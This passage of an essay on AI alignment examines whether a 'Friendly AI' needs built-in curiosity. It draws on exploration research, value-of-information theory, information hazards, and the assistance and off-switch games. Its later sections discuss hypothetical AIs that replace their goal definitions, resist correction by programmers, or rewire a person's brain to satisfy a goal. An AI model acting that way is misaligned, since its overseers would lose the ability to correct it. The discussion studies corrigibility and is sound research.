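In one set of experiments, the programs steered simulated robots through mazes. The goal-directed version selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, measured in a straight line. The harder maze had dead ends that ran close to the exit, and the correct route led away from it at first. Goal-directed selection solved this maze in three of 40 attempts, and random selection solved it in four. Novelty search solved it in 39, although it had no information about where the exit was. Once robots had ended up in every dead end, the only way to do something new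 was to find the way out.

Straight-line distance was a poor stand-in for the goal of getting out, so its failure doesn't show that a mind should forget its goal and follow its curiosity. A planner with a map of the maze would have headed away from the exit without any love of novelty. The researchers also valued novelty as a means, since they checked whether each robot had got out and stopped once one had. Novelty worked only because the walls limited the number of new places a robot could reach. When the researchers removed two outer walls, robots could reach new places just by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in five of 100 attempts and goal-directed selection in two, a difference too small to mean much.

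But original research may be more like the maze than the bird's corridors. Nobody has a map of undiscovered theories, and an early step towards a great discovery may seem to lead away from anything useful. If so, even a very intelligent mind may be unable to foresee how an idle question could lead to a cure. It can still notice that idle questions have led to cures in the past and set aside some time for them.

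### Exploration in current AI systems

Developers of language models have recently rediscovered that an internal reward that differs from the goal can be useful. They often train a model on problems with checkable answers and reward it for getting them right. The model can then settle too early on a few familiar approaches, so many developers add a bonus for exploring. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen variations, including bonuses for uncertainty, for reasoning that differs in meaning from earlier attempts and for correct answers to which the model had assigned a low probability.

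Tuyls, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, trained a model with a bonus for unusual answers, using the model's internal activity to measure how unusual each answer was. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school pupils, the model was as likely to find at least one correct answer in 80 attempts at a problem as a model with standard training was in 256. In the terms of Sorg and colleagues, correct answers were the objective reward, and a bounded learner earned more of it by also pursuing unusual answers.

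The bonus depends heavily on the definition of novelty. *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, reports trouble with the obvious method, which is to count how often each pattern of reasoning has come up and reward the rare ones. The exact calculation took too much computation, and a simpler version could not tell different kinds of reasoning apart. The paper's method therefore rewards answers that are novel to the model itself.

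Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling this curiosity, because it rewards a model for varied output, and a model can vary its output without learning anything about the world. They define a curious agent as one that predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions partly to learn from them, and retains what it learns. They argue that current language-model agents mostly sample different actions at random instead. But they credit systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve with discovering mathematical algorithms, though people had to supply the problems.

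That is some evidence that a system can create knowledge without loving it. These systems search for whatever raises a score. A Friendly AI would have to derive its problems from the goal of Friendliness, and "help people" is a much vaguer instruction than "find a faster algorithm". Amayuelas and colleagues would count an agent as open-endedly curious only if it chose its own lines of inquiry, and they know of no system that does this while also meeting their other conditions.

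An agent can also learn to explore without a bonus for exploring. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a small language model to choose among three slot machines with fixed but unknown odds, rewarding it only for winning. On their scale, random play scored 0 and perfect knowledge of the odds scored 1. When the same machines stayed in place for 30 rounds on average, the model scored 0.70, while two standard methods with built-in randomness scored 0.61 and 0.50. The model's score fell to 0.04 when the machines changed after almost every round, which made trying them out pointless, and to about zero when the researchers cut its memory to a few recent plays.

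This looks like exploration purely as a means, since the model explores only when the information is useful. Foresight mattered less than the researchers had expected. When they trained the model to optimize only for the current round, it explored the slot machines just as well, although its score dropped from 0.67 to 0.41 in a harder task, crossing a grid with hidden holes. But the model did not have to discover the value of exploring on its own, because the researchers trained it on records of random play that had already tried everything.

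Larger agents working on realistic tasks often ignore useful information they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in the environments of three standard tests. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, the agents came across the solution in about 80 per cent of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent. On AppWorld, which involves everyday jobs such as managing e-mail, in 97.5 per cent of attempts one model saw a notice that a certain command would return the complete solution, but it used the command in only 0.5 per cent.

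Some agents may have ignored the solutions because they thought using them was cheating, which would show good character rather than poor curiosity, but that can't be the whole explanation. The same model was more willing to use a solution when it had more time to think. On Terminal-Bench, it followed up 18 per cent of the solutions it found at the lowest level of reasoning effort, 37 per cent at the middle level and 46 per cent at the highest. Instructions to explore first also improved results by an average of 2.6 percentage points on the ordinary versions of the tests, where there was nothing to cheat with.

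We should expect the rise with reasoning effort if a mind needs less built-in curiosity as it gets better at working out what information is for. But extra reasoning made almost no difference on AppWorld. A dedicated file-editing tool made agents complete more tasks but investigate less, and further training on a narrow range of tasks also tended to make them less inquisitive. So an agent can become more competent without becoming more alert to what it might learn. All the models dated from 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

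For a seed AI, the choice of learning method matters most in self-improvement. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would be beneficial. This is the strictest form of Yudkowsky's derivation, since the program must prove that each change is a means to its goal before making it. Such proofs are extremely hard to find for realistic programs.

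*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system tests each new version on programming problems instead of proving that the change helps. It keeps an archive of all the versions it discovers, including those that score worse than their parents, because a weaker version may lead to a much stronger one. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor and compares it with a version that has no archive. In that version, each new agent replaces the last, so the system cannot return to an earlier agent after a bad change.

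The agent in the original system could not change how the archive worked or how the system chose which version to develop next. The designers fixed both and left removing that restriction to future work. A later system, Dream-RSI, has partly removed it. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI writes out its policies for exploring, tests changes to them in simulations built from the record of its past discoveries, and then uses the improved policies.

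### Whether any mind is capable enough

No physical mind could consider every possible action. The unsigned message presented doing so as an ideal, and the conjecture by Sorg and colleagues is about agents without limits. If "sufficiently capable" means unlimited, the claim that a Friendly AI could do without built-in curiosity doesn't apply to any mind that will ever be built.

But a mind can be good enough for a particular task without being unlimited. The bird needed a planning depth of eight, and a depth of nine would have added nothing. A transhuman mind might likewise see far enough ahead to judge the worth of most of what humans study. It could probably see why a doctor should learn anatomy, and perhaps why someone should spend ten years on the immune system.

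But a seed AI would not stay within that range. Once it had learned everything whose use it could easily foresee, it would be left with questions whose use it could not foresee. A more powerful version would reach the same point with harder questions. Its world would also include other capable minds, perhaps copies of itself, whose future discoveries it could predict only by making them first. So we should expect the capability needed to do without built-in curiosity to rise as the AI becomes more capable.

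Calculating whether something is worth learning also takes time. Suppose an AI needs half an hour to estimate whether an hour's reading would be worthwhile. If it does this before every hour of reading, it spends a third of its time on estimates. Greater speed doesn't remove the problem, because a faster AI also reads faster. At some point, any finite mind does better by following a rule, such as spending an hour a day on whatever looks odd.

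### A habit of exploring and a goal of learning

Such a rule is built-in curiosity in one sense, because the AI explores without asking each time what the exploring is for. But the rule need not be a final goal. Once a year, the AI could spend half an hour comparing what it had learned from 365 hours of reading with what else it could have done with that time, and then read more or less the next year. An AI that wanted only to help people could keep the rule because it had led to more cures than any alternative it could think of would have, much as a doctor might read one journal from outside her field every week because she finds it useful.

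The novelty bonus in the experiments, by contrast, was part of the agent's goal. In Sorg's framework, the agent's goal is its internal reward, and only the designer knows why the agent has it. In the experiment with the invisible worm, the best mix of rewards gave the bird 0.147 for eating and up to 0.989 for novelty. To the bird, an action it hadn't taken for ten steps was worth about six times as much as a worm. It ate well because looking for novelty in three short corridors kept leading it to worms. In a larger world with endless new places and little food, the same bird might keep exploring until it starved.

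A drive that suits a limited mind may become harmful as the mind or its surroundings change. In a simple case that researchers have known about for decades, an agent rewarded for being surprised may sit watching random static on a television, because it can never predict what comes next. Rewarding the agent for getting better at prediction avoids this problem, since it can't get better at predicting static. An agent that explored only to help people would not need this change to its reward, because it could work out that watching static had never helped anyone and stop.

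In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis proposed a partial remedy that adjusts the agent's internal reward during its life to improve its performance on the designer's goal. A novelty bonus that shrinks when it stops helping the agent find worms is much closer to a habit under review. Goertzel similarly suggested that designers might one day remove the health goal, though in that case people would do the reviewing. Ideally, a Friendly AI would review such habits itself and judge them by whether they serve Friendliness.

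This means the claim requires a less capable mind. The AI has to know that it is ignorant, keep a fair record of what its exploring has led to, and understand its goal well enough to tell whether the results have served that goal. It doesn't have to foresee the use of most facts. Until a young AI could do this, it could rely on its programmers' affirmations.

Developers may struggle to tell which of the two they have made. A model that earned a novelty bonus throughout its training may come out with a useful habit or with a liking for novelty itself, and either would lead it to explore whenever exploring was useful. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a test for curiosity that could help. It offers an agent several actions of about equal value to its task and checks whether it prefers the most informative one. An AI with only a habit might also choose that action at first. The test would reveal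 more after the AI had learned that the information was useless, because an AI that explored only as a means should then stop spending resources to get it.

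## How much knowledge a Friendly goal justifies acquiring

An AI that learned only to help people would have to weigh how much each piece of knowledge would help them against what they would give up for it. Suppose it must choose between two treatments for the same disease. Treatment A will certainly help 600 patients. Treatment B is new and equally likely to help 900 patients or 200. If the AI has to choose now, it should choose A, because B would help only 550 patients on average.

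Now suppose a laboratory test would show for certain how good B is. Half the time the AI would find that B helps 900 patients, and would use it. The other half of the time it would use A and help 600. On average it would help 750, 150 more than without the test. So the AI should pay for the test if the same money could otherwise help 100 patients, but not if it could help 200. An AI that also valued knowledge for its own sake might run the test in either case.

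A less reliable test is worth less. If its result were right 80 per cent of the time, the AI would help 680 patients on average, so the test would be worth as much as helping 80 patients. If it were right only 57 per cent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because A would be the better choice even after a result in favour of B.

### Why free evidence never hurts a good decision-maker

If the test were free, the AI could never expect to do worse by running it. In a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, credits the American statistician L. J. Savage with a version from 1954, and the British philosopher Frank Ramsey with a sketch in two unpublished pages from the 1920s.

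Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* explains the proof with an analogy. Suppose the United States government wants to maximize people's total after-tax income and has a list of national tax systems to choose from. If it could pick the best system on the list for each state separately, the total could not fall, because no state would do worse than under a single national system.

The possible results of a test correspond to the states. An AI that looks first can choose the best action for each result, whereas an AI that acts now has to choose one action for all of them. If *e* is a possible result, P(*e*) is its probability and EU(*a*, *e*) is the expected utility of action *a* given that result, then:

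- Learning first is worth the sum, over all results, of P(*e*) × the highest EU(*a*, *e*) that any action offers.
- Acting now is worth the highest total that any single action offers when we add up P(*e*) × EU(*a*, *e*) over all results.

For every result, the action the AI would choose after seeing it is at least as good as the one it would choose now, so the average over results is at least as high too. If the same action is best whatever the test shows, the two averages are equal and the evidence is worth nothing.

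The philosopher Graham Oddie proved a similar theorem in 1997 for agents that value accurate beliefs for their own sake. Such an agent expects to gain from any free evidence that might change its beliefs, even if the evidence could not change its actions. If someone offered it a free count of the leaves on an oak, it would accept. An AI that wanted only to be Friendly would be indifferent to the offer, and would decline if the count took any effort.

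Good's proof assumes that the information is free, meaning that getting it takes no money, time or other resources and forgoes no opportunities. It also assumes that looking changes nothing on which success depends, and that the AI is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly and then pick the best action. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser, who learns correctly but then chooses the worst option. A seed AI that might change its own goals as it learned could not be certain of picking the best action either.

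The outcomes must also be worth just as much to someone who already knows the answer. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. Reading a plot summary first would make her choice better informed, but it would also spoil the novel.

### Delay and harm

Patients often can't wait for a test. Suppose that 20 fewer of them recover for each week of delay, whichever treatment the AI chooses. A five-week test would reduce the average number of recoveries from 750 to 650, which is still better than the 600 expected without a test. An eight-week test would reduce it to 590, so the AI should give everyone treatment A without waiting.

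But if 1,000 people catch the disease every year, the AI will face the same choice next year and will already know the answer. The eight-week test loses 160 recoveries once but gains 150 in each following year, so the AI should run it after all.

An inquiry can also damage the thing it investigates. Skyrms recalls a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Medical research can resemble this when the only way to find out whether a drug is dangerous is to give it to people.

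Suppose a trial of treatment B would injure ten people who had not agreed to take part. If only the numbers mattered, the AI should accept ten injuries to gain 150 recoveries. But Yudkowsky's working model of Friendliness includes not causing people harm they have not chosen, so his AI would have a strong reason to look for volunteers or a safer test. If it couldn't find either, it might have to do without the knowledge.

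Learning about people can wrong them even if it does not injure them. The AI might choose better treatments if it read every patient's diary, but many patients would object to its knowing what they had written. Bostrom (2011) observes in *Information Hazards* that people value their privacy and may feel that someone has violated it simply by knowing certain things about them.

### Knowledge that other people could misuse

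Bostrom's paper catalogues ways true information can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger may lie in details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or in a general idea. For example, once people know that a nuclear bomb is possible, a capable team can work out the rest. Even publicly available facts become more dangerous when somebody draws attention to them, because an attacker would otherwise have to search through countless ways of doing harm.

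These hazards come mostly from spreading information, so an AI could learn dangerous things and keep them secret, but secrets can leak. Suppose a study of a virus would save 150 patients, but if the results leaked, someone would use them to kill a million people. The study would be worth doing only if the chance of a leak were below about 1 in 6,700. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may also infer that the idea is valuable, as Bostrom warns. If a very productive AI suddenly stopped publishing on one virus, people might guess that it had found something dangerous.

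Information can also cause harm that nobody intends. Insurance works partly because people don't know which of them will fall ill. If the AI discovered how to predict everyone's illnesses from their genes, healthy people might stop buying insurance and sick people might be unable to afford it. Bostrom suggests that public health care for everyone would solve this problem, so the AI would not necessarily have to give up the research, and might only have to wait until the people it served had set up such a system.

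Many of the physicists whose research led to the atomic bomb had entered the field for the joy of discovery, and Bostrom writes that they found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths. An AI that wanted only to help people should find it easier to stop such research, because it would have no joy of its own to weigh against the danger. But it would still have to recognize the danger in time, and some of the earliest relevant work was basic research on atoms and particles, done years before anyone planned a weapon.

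Refusing to learn is dangerous too. An AI that never studied viruses could not help much in an epidemic. Bostrom thinks that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that even after counting the hazards, we may be investing too little in finding things out. His catalogue of hazards is therefore a reason to examine dangerous fields one by one rather than to prefer ignorance in general.

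### When it helps to be ignorant

Bostrom uses the game of chicken to show that information can weaken a player who has it. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer judge when to swerve, so if the other driver sees the blindfold and does not want to die, he has to give way.

Blackmail is similar, because it only works if the victim receives the threat. A Friendly AI would be an obvious target, since anyone could threaten it by threatening people. If everyone knew that it deleted threats unread, they would have less reason to make them. But some threats also contain information that could save the hostages, and the AI would miss it.

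Using more information can leave an agent worse off when someone else has predicted its choice, even if the predictor means well. Schwarz imagines a psychologist who has worked out which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence about them, and has put a dollar in that box. You get the dollar if you choose without evidence, but only 90 cents on average if you follow a note that names the right box 90 per cent of the time. Similarly, a hospital might stock whichever drug it expected the AI to prescribe. The AI would then do better to prescribe as usual than to rely on a stock report that was sometimes wrong.

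Skyrms discusses a better-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem. A psychologist who predicts people's choices fairly well offers you a closed box and a second box containing $1,000. She has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Suppose she lets you look inside the closed box before you choose. Some philosophers accept evidential decision theory, the view that we should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. On this view, you should refuse to look, because you would then take both boxes whatever you saw, and being a person who takes both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Skyrms therefore counts this as a case where Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory.

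Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception that doesn't involve other people. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. You can judge its position only to within one place. You may buy a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the number is odd, a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if it is even, or neither. If the hand points to 52, you learn only that it points to 51, 52 or 53. Two of those numbers are odd, so you buy the ticket for odd and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so you would do better not to look.

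This example works only if you can't tell exactly what you have learned, and philosophers disagree about whether perception is ever like that. If you knew your evidence was "51, 52 or 53", you could work out that the hand was at 52, since no other position gives that evidence. An AI that kept an exact record of its camera's output could often avoid the problem.

The resources and time that learning takes will matter in almost every decision a Friendly AI makes, but harm and misuse can matter far more in a single decision. Concern about harm and misuse also distinguishes Friendliness from most other goals. An AI that wanted only to calculate pi would not care whether its research on viruses killed anyone, unless the deaths interrupted the calculation. A Friendly AI would care about every victim, so it would have reason to learn less about some subjects. The strategic cases would matter only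 where others could observe or predict what the AI knew, though that might happen often if several AIs could read one another's code.

### What a proof is worth

An AI can also learn by thinking, without observing anything new. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that the software in a new drug pump can never deliver a fatal dose. The pump will help 1,000 patients if the software is safe and kill 5,000 if it is not. If one death cancels out the benefit to one patient, using the pump now would help a net 400 patients on average (900 minus 500). The AI has the complete program, which is all the information it needs to determine whether the software is safe, but it has not yet worked out the answer.

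If the AI could prove whether the software was safe, it would use the pump only if the proof showed that the software was safe. It would then help 900 patients on average, 500 more than it would without the proof, so the proof is worth up to 500 patients. If a month of computing has a 40 per cent chance of settling the question, and a failed attempt reveals nothing, the month is worth up to 200 patients. Computer scientists call this the value of computation. If the same computers could help 300 patients by planning surgery instead, the AI should use them for that.

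Skyrms extends Good's theorem to this kind of thinking. The AI can trust the process without knowing what its reasoning will look like, but trusting it means that its current confidence must equal the average of the confidence levels it might reach. In the pump example, it has a 90 per cent chance of becoming certain that the software is safe and a 10 per cent chance of becoming certain that it is not, so the average is 90 per cent. If it expected a month of thought to make it more confident on average, it should already be more confident.

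So the AI can value a proof merely as a means, like any other evidence, if it knows what question the proof would answer and how it would use the answer. Mathematicians begin much of their work without knowing either.

### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Good's theorem applies to fixed lists of actions and possibilities. In the treatment example, the AI knows that B exists and that it will help either 900 patients or 200. But before somebody invented B, it was not on anyone's list.

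We could try to value an invention in the same way. If treatment A would help 600 patients and the AI has a 5 per cent chance of inventing a treatment C that would help 2,000, the attempt would help an extra 70 patients on average. But it is hard to see how the AI could estimate either the 5 per cent or the 2,000 before it knows what C is.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no scientific method can predict what we will know. If someone could predict the full content of a future theory, we would already have it. The physicist David Deutsch developed the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), pointing out that people in 1900 did not consider nuclear power or the internet unlikely, because they had never thought of them. An AI in 1900 therefore could not have studied physics for the sake of the internet.

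But an AI could judge a kind of research by its past results, as it would judge a habit of exploring, without predicting what the next project will find. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down this year, but can estimate how many will. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar reply. A mind that relied on past cases might always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, but dig up a discoloured patch of ground only when digging took little effort.

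The supplement also argues that such a mind could choose what to study better than human curiosity does, since that curiosity evolved long before science. Students may enjoy the story that an angry Thor throws lightning bolts and be bored by the mathematics that explains lightning, although the mathematics is much more useful. An AI that chose what to study by its usefulness would study the mathematics.

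An AI could estimate the value of a research project from the average result of past projects in the same field. If 1,000 projects had led to ten cures that each helped 5,000 people, the average project would have helped 50. The AI could then justify another project that used resources that could otherwise help 20 people. But the value of research may depend mostly on very rare successes, which would make this estimate unreliable. Suppose that one project in a million leads to something like antibiotics and helps a billion people, so that the average project helps 1,000. A record of 1,000 projects would almost certainly include no such success, and the AI would greatly underestimate the field. If the record happened to include one, the AI would conclude that the average project helps a million people.

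A longer record would help, and an AI could read far more history than any person. But old successes may be a poor guide if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and a really new kind of question has no record, so the AI would have to decide which older questions it resembled. Deutsch goes further and rejects assigning probabilities to events that depend on knowledge nobody has yet created.

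If he is right, the AI cannot calculate the value of original research. Built-in curiosity would not solve the problem, because designers would still have to decide how strong to make it, with only the same history as evidence. Popper and Deutsch's argument is a better objection to exact budgets than to treating learning as a means. Two equally Friendly AIs could study the same history and reasonably devote very different amounts of resources to idle questions.

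### When learning would stop

An AI that learned only as a means to Friendliness might give up some of its information processing once it knew enough. Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of a creature that gives up processing it no longer needs. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, imagined a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would work hard to find better ways to collect materials and make paperclips. As improvements became smaller and harder to find, it would think less and manufacture more. In the end it would repeat the best method it had found without ever getting bored.

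*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* has a version in which the AI wants to eat excellent cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible recipe, without ever making the same cheesecake twice. Once the likely improvements had become tiny, it would turn all the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake. One galaxy is a tiny share of the AI's resources, but it would support far more research than humans have ever done.

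When an AI should stop learning depends on how quickly the benefits shrink. Suppose that the first year of research into a disease will help 1,000 people, that each further year will help half as many as the last, and that a year of research uses resources that could otherwise help 100 people. The fourth year would help 125 people and the fifth only about 63, so the AI should stop after four years. If the disease were 100 times as common, the AI should stop after ten years, only six years later, because the benefits shrink so fast.

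Research may not follow such a pattern. One discovery can make others possible, as the microscope did, and Deutsch argues that knowledge can grow without limit. If he is right about that too, more research might always be worth the time and resources a Friendly AI used for it. Even an AI that had finished physics would have to keep learning about the people it served, because people, unlike paperclips, keep changing. They have children, move house, change their minds and catch new diseases.

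A limited goal would not guarantee that an AI stops early either. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could keep recounting them in case it had made a mistake, as long as it had nothing better to do. A Friendly AI would usually have something better to do, since there would be other people to help.

### Love of novelty

Unlike the paperclip machine, people would still want new things at the end. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* argues that humans value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. We do not mind repeating very basic activities, such as breathing, or very general ones, such as thinking, but we want variety in the activities between those extremes. Someone who plays the same level of a video game for ever is missing something that most of us value, even if the colours change slightly each time.

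Yudkowsky denied that the human taste for novelty was the most efficient way to explore. A good optimiser might look as restless as a person while much was still unknown, because it would keep trying new methods. It would stop when it no longer expected to find a better one, whereas people would still want something new.

Yudkowsky may have exaggerated how much people want to learn. Commenters on the essay pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, and that some can enjoy the same racing game thousands of times. A Friendly AI should not force variety on people who are content without it.

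For people who want variety, Friendliness would justify creating knowledge that has no other use. The AI might compose music, invent games or study the early universe because somebody wanted the results. It would not need to enjoy any of this. If everyone lost interest in the early universe, the AI would have no reason to study it unless it expected the research to help people in some other way.

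### Discoveries for people to make

Many people also want to find things out for themselves. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman considers the worry that machines will use up the discoveries that could have given people's lives a purpose, since nobody can be the first to see a place that someone else has already seen. He partly wants this worry to be justified, but has come to think that discoveries matter because of their consequences, including the discoverer's joy, rather than because someone was first.

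If the joy is what matters, people could still have it after an AI had found the answer, provided the AI didn't tell them. *Joy in Discovery*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, accepts that someone may have more fun solving a puzzle than hearing the solution. Similarly, when Bostrom's father missed an important football match because of work, he avoided the news so that he could enjoy the repeat, but Bostrom's grandfather could never resist dropping hints. A Friendly AI would have to avoid giving such hints.

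This would not satisfy some people. A mathematician who has spent 20 years on a theorem may want to prove it before any AI does, as well as before any other person. The AI would have to leave the theorem alone to respect that wish. An AI that wanted only to help people could do so without regret, but one with its own love of discovery would have a reason to work on the theorem itself, and would probably prove it first.

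Leaving a cure for people to discover would be much harder to justify. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and the AI could cure it now while human scientists would need ten more years. Ten million people would die during the wait, and no amount of pleasure in discovering the cure could make up for that. So a Friendly AI might hand over the cure at once and leave the scientists to find out for themselves why it works.

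An AI cannot easily know in advance which discoveries can wait. Number theory, the study of whole numbers, had few practical uses for centuries before people began using it to keep messages secret. If an AI left an apparently useless subject to human researchers, it might delay a discovery that could have saved lives, and it could not find out whether this was so without doing at least some of the research itself.

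## Learning what Friendliness requires

A Friendly AI has to learn about its goal as well as the means to it. An AI built to calculate pi can know its goal completely before it learns anything else, but nobody has written down everything that helping people involves. Goertzel put human happiness among his "Hard" values because no programmer could define it in code. An AI might know all about knee surgery and still not know whether a particular woman of 85 would want the operation.

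### A goal the AI can be wrong about

*Creating Friendly AI* explains how an AI could learn what Friendliness requires, using what Yudkowsky called external reference semantics. The AI treats its description of Friendliness as a set of guesses about something outside itself. Those guesses may be wrong, and changing them does not change what is Friendly, just as an astronomer who rewrites a description of Mars does not change Mars.

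An AI whose goal is to achieve whatever its memory holds under the heading "Friendliness" could succeed by replacing the contents with something easier, such as counting to ten. An AI whose goal is a fixed description, such as fulfilling requests without violating anyone's wishes, has no reason to cheat in this way, but it will resist correction when its programmers find a mistake in the description. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that aims at real Friendliness and thinks its description is, say, 92 per cent likely to be right. It would gain nothing by editing the description, and it would welcome corrections as information.

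An AI that is certain of its goals resists changes to them because it judges each change by the goals it already has. But if it suspects that one of its goals is a mistake, it can reason that its programmers are more likely to remove a wrong goal than a right one, so letting them remove this one improves its chances of being Friendly.

Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to ask questions. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. Usually the doubt about the description doesn't affect which plan the AI chooses, because it lowers every plan's score equally. It matters if a plan would cut the AI off from its programmers, since the AI could then never find out what it had got wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can't tell whether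 Friendliness means X or Y has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it guesses and a 90 per cent chance if it asks.

The AI also treats the programmers' silence as evidence in favour of an action, because it expects them to speak up about harmful ones. If it is 90 per cent confident that an action is Friendly, their silence raises its confidence to about 95 per cent.

Yudkowsky illustrated the need for all this with a series of comic dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer objects, an AI with a fixed goal goes ahead anyway. Another version, whose goal is the programmer's satisfaction, plans to rewire his brain to make him satisfied. In the last dialogue, the AI has external reference semantics and some other safeguards. It reasons that a ten-second delay would do much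 less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake, so it checks with the programmer first.

### Why the AI needs practice

A seed AI might spend nearly all its time on self-improvement, but Yudkowsky wanted it to keep gaining experience of present-day Friendliness. In one of his examples, a commercial AI is 98 per cent confident that fulfilling a user's request leads to Friendliness. To find the exceptions, it has to fulfil requests and learn which ones did harm. It might then form a narrower rule, such as not fulfilling requests from Saddam Hussein. An AI that improved itself for 20 years without dealing with anyone would still have the same untested belief, and it would be far more powerful when it made its first mistakes.

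An AI also learns through practice to distinguish what people say from what they mean. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. The AI can learn from cases like this that typed words are only evidence of what the programmer meant.

The programmer's intentions may also be mistaken. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him. To help Fred, an AI has to learn where the diamond is as well as what he wants. Yudkowsky thought that if people's wishes are too confused or unpredictable for a young AI to work out, it should leave the problem and call a programmer, or shut down, instead of guessing.

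### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expresses a similar idea as a mathematical model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ (theta) that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches her act.

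The robot has a reason to learn θ, what the person wants, because it will get more reward if it knows this. The designers don't reward the learning itself. The robot also doesn't adopt her desires as its own. If she reaches for coffee every morning, it learns to make her coffee without wanting any for itself.

In one example, the person makes two items of office supplies while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Her own work would be worth the most, 1.02, if she made two staples, but a robot that took this as a sign of a strong preference would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her work is worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1, so a robot that learns from people also gives them a reason to teach it.

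### When asking beats acting

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same four researchers (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied a simpler choice. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a person can let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

The woman with the bad knee faces an AI with much the same options. The AI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she would want the operation. It would be worth 10 units to her if she would want it and −30 if she wouldn't.

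| What the AI does | If she wants the operation | If she does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates without asking | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks her first | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Asking is worth 6 units more than operating immediately. This is again the value of information, this time about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan might be either good or bad for her.

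People don't always choose rationally. If the woman gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, asking is worth 7.3 on average, which is still much better than 2. But if the AI becomes 99 per cent sure that she wants the operation, operating without asking is worth 9.6 and asking only 9.39, so it would not ask. Sometimes it makes sense for a machine not to defer. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

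Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because an AI with no idea what people want would be safe to correct but of little use.

### Assistants that learn what people want

Early experiments with assistance games were simple, with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the building game Minecraft, in which an assistant had to help build a house from a plan that only the person could see, out of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the actions the person needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper cut them only to 241.

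Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would remove others.

Laidlaw and colleagues first gave an assistant only the shared reward and a standard learning algorithm. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. The successful assistant had a separate component that the researchers trained directly to predict the plan. It still chose its actions by how much they would help to build the house, so learning was not a second goal. The goal of building the house gave the assistant a reason to learn the plan, but that was not enough without a component built to do so.

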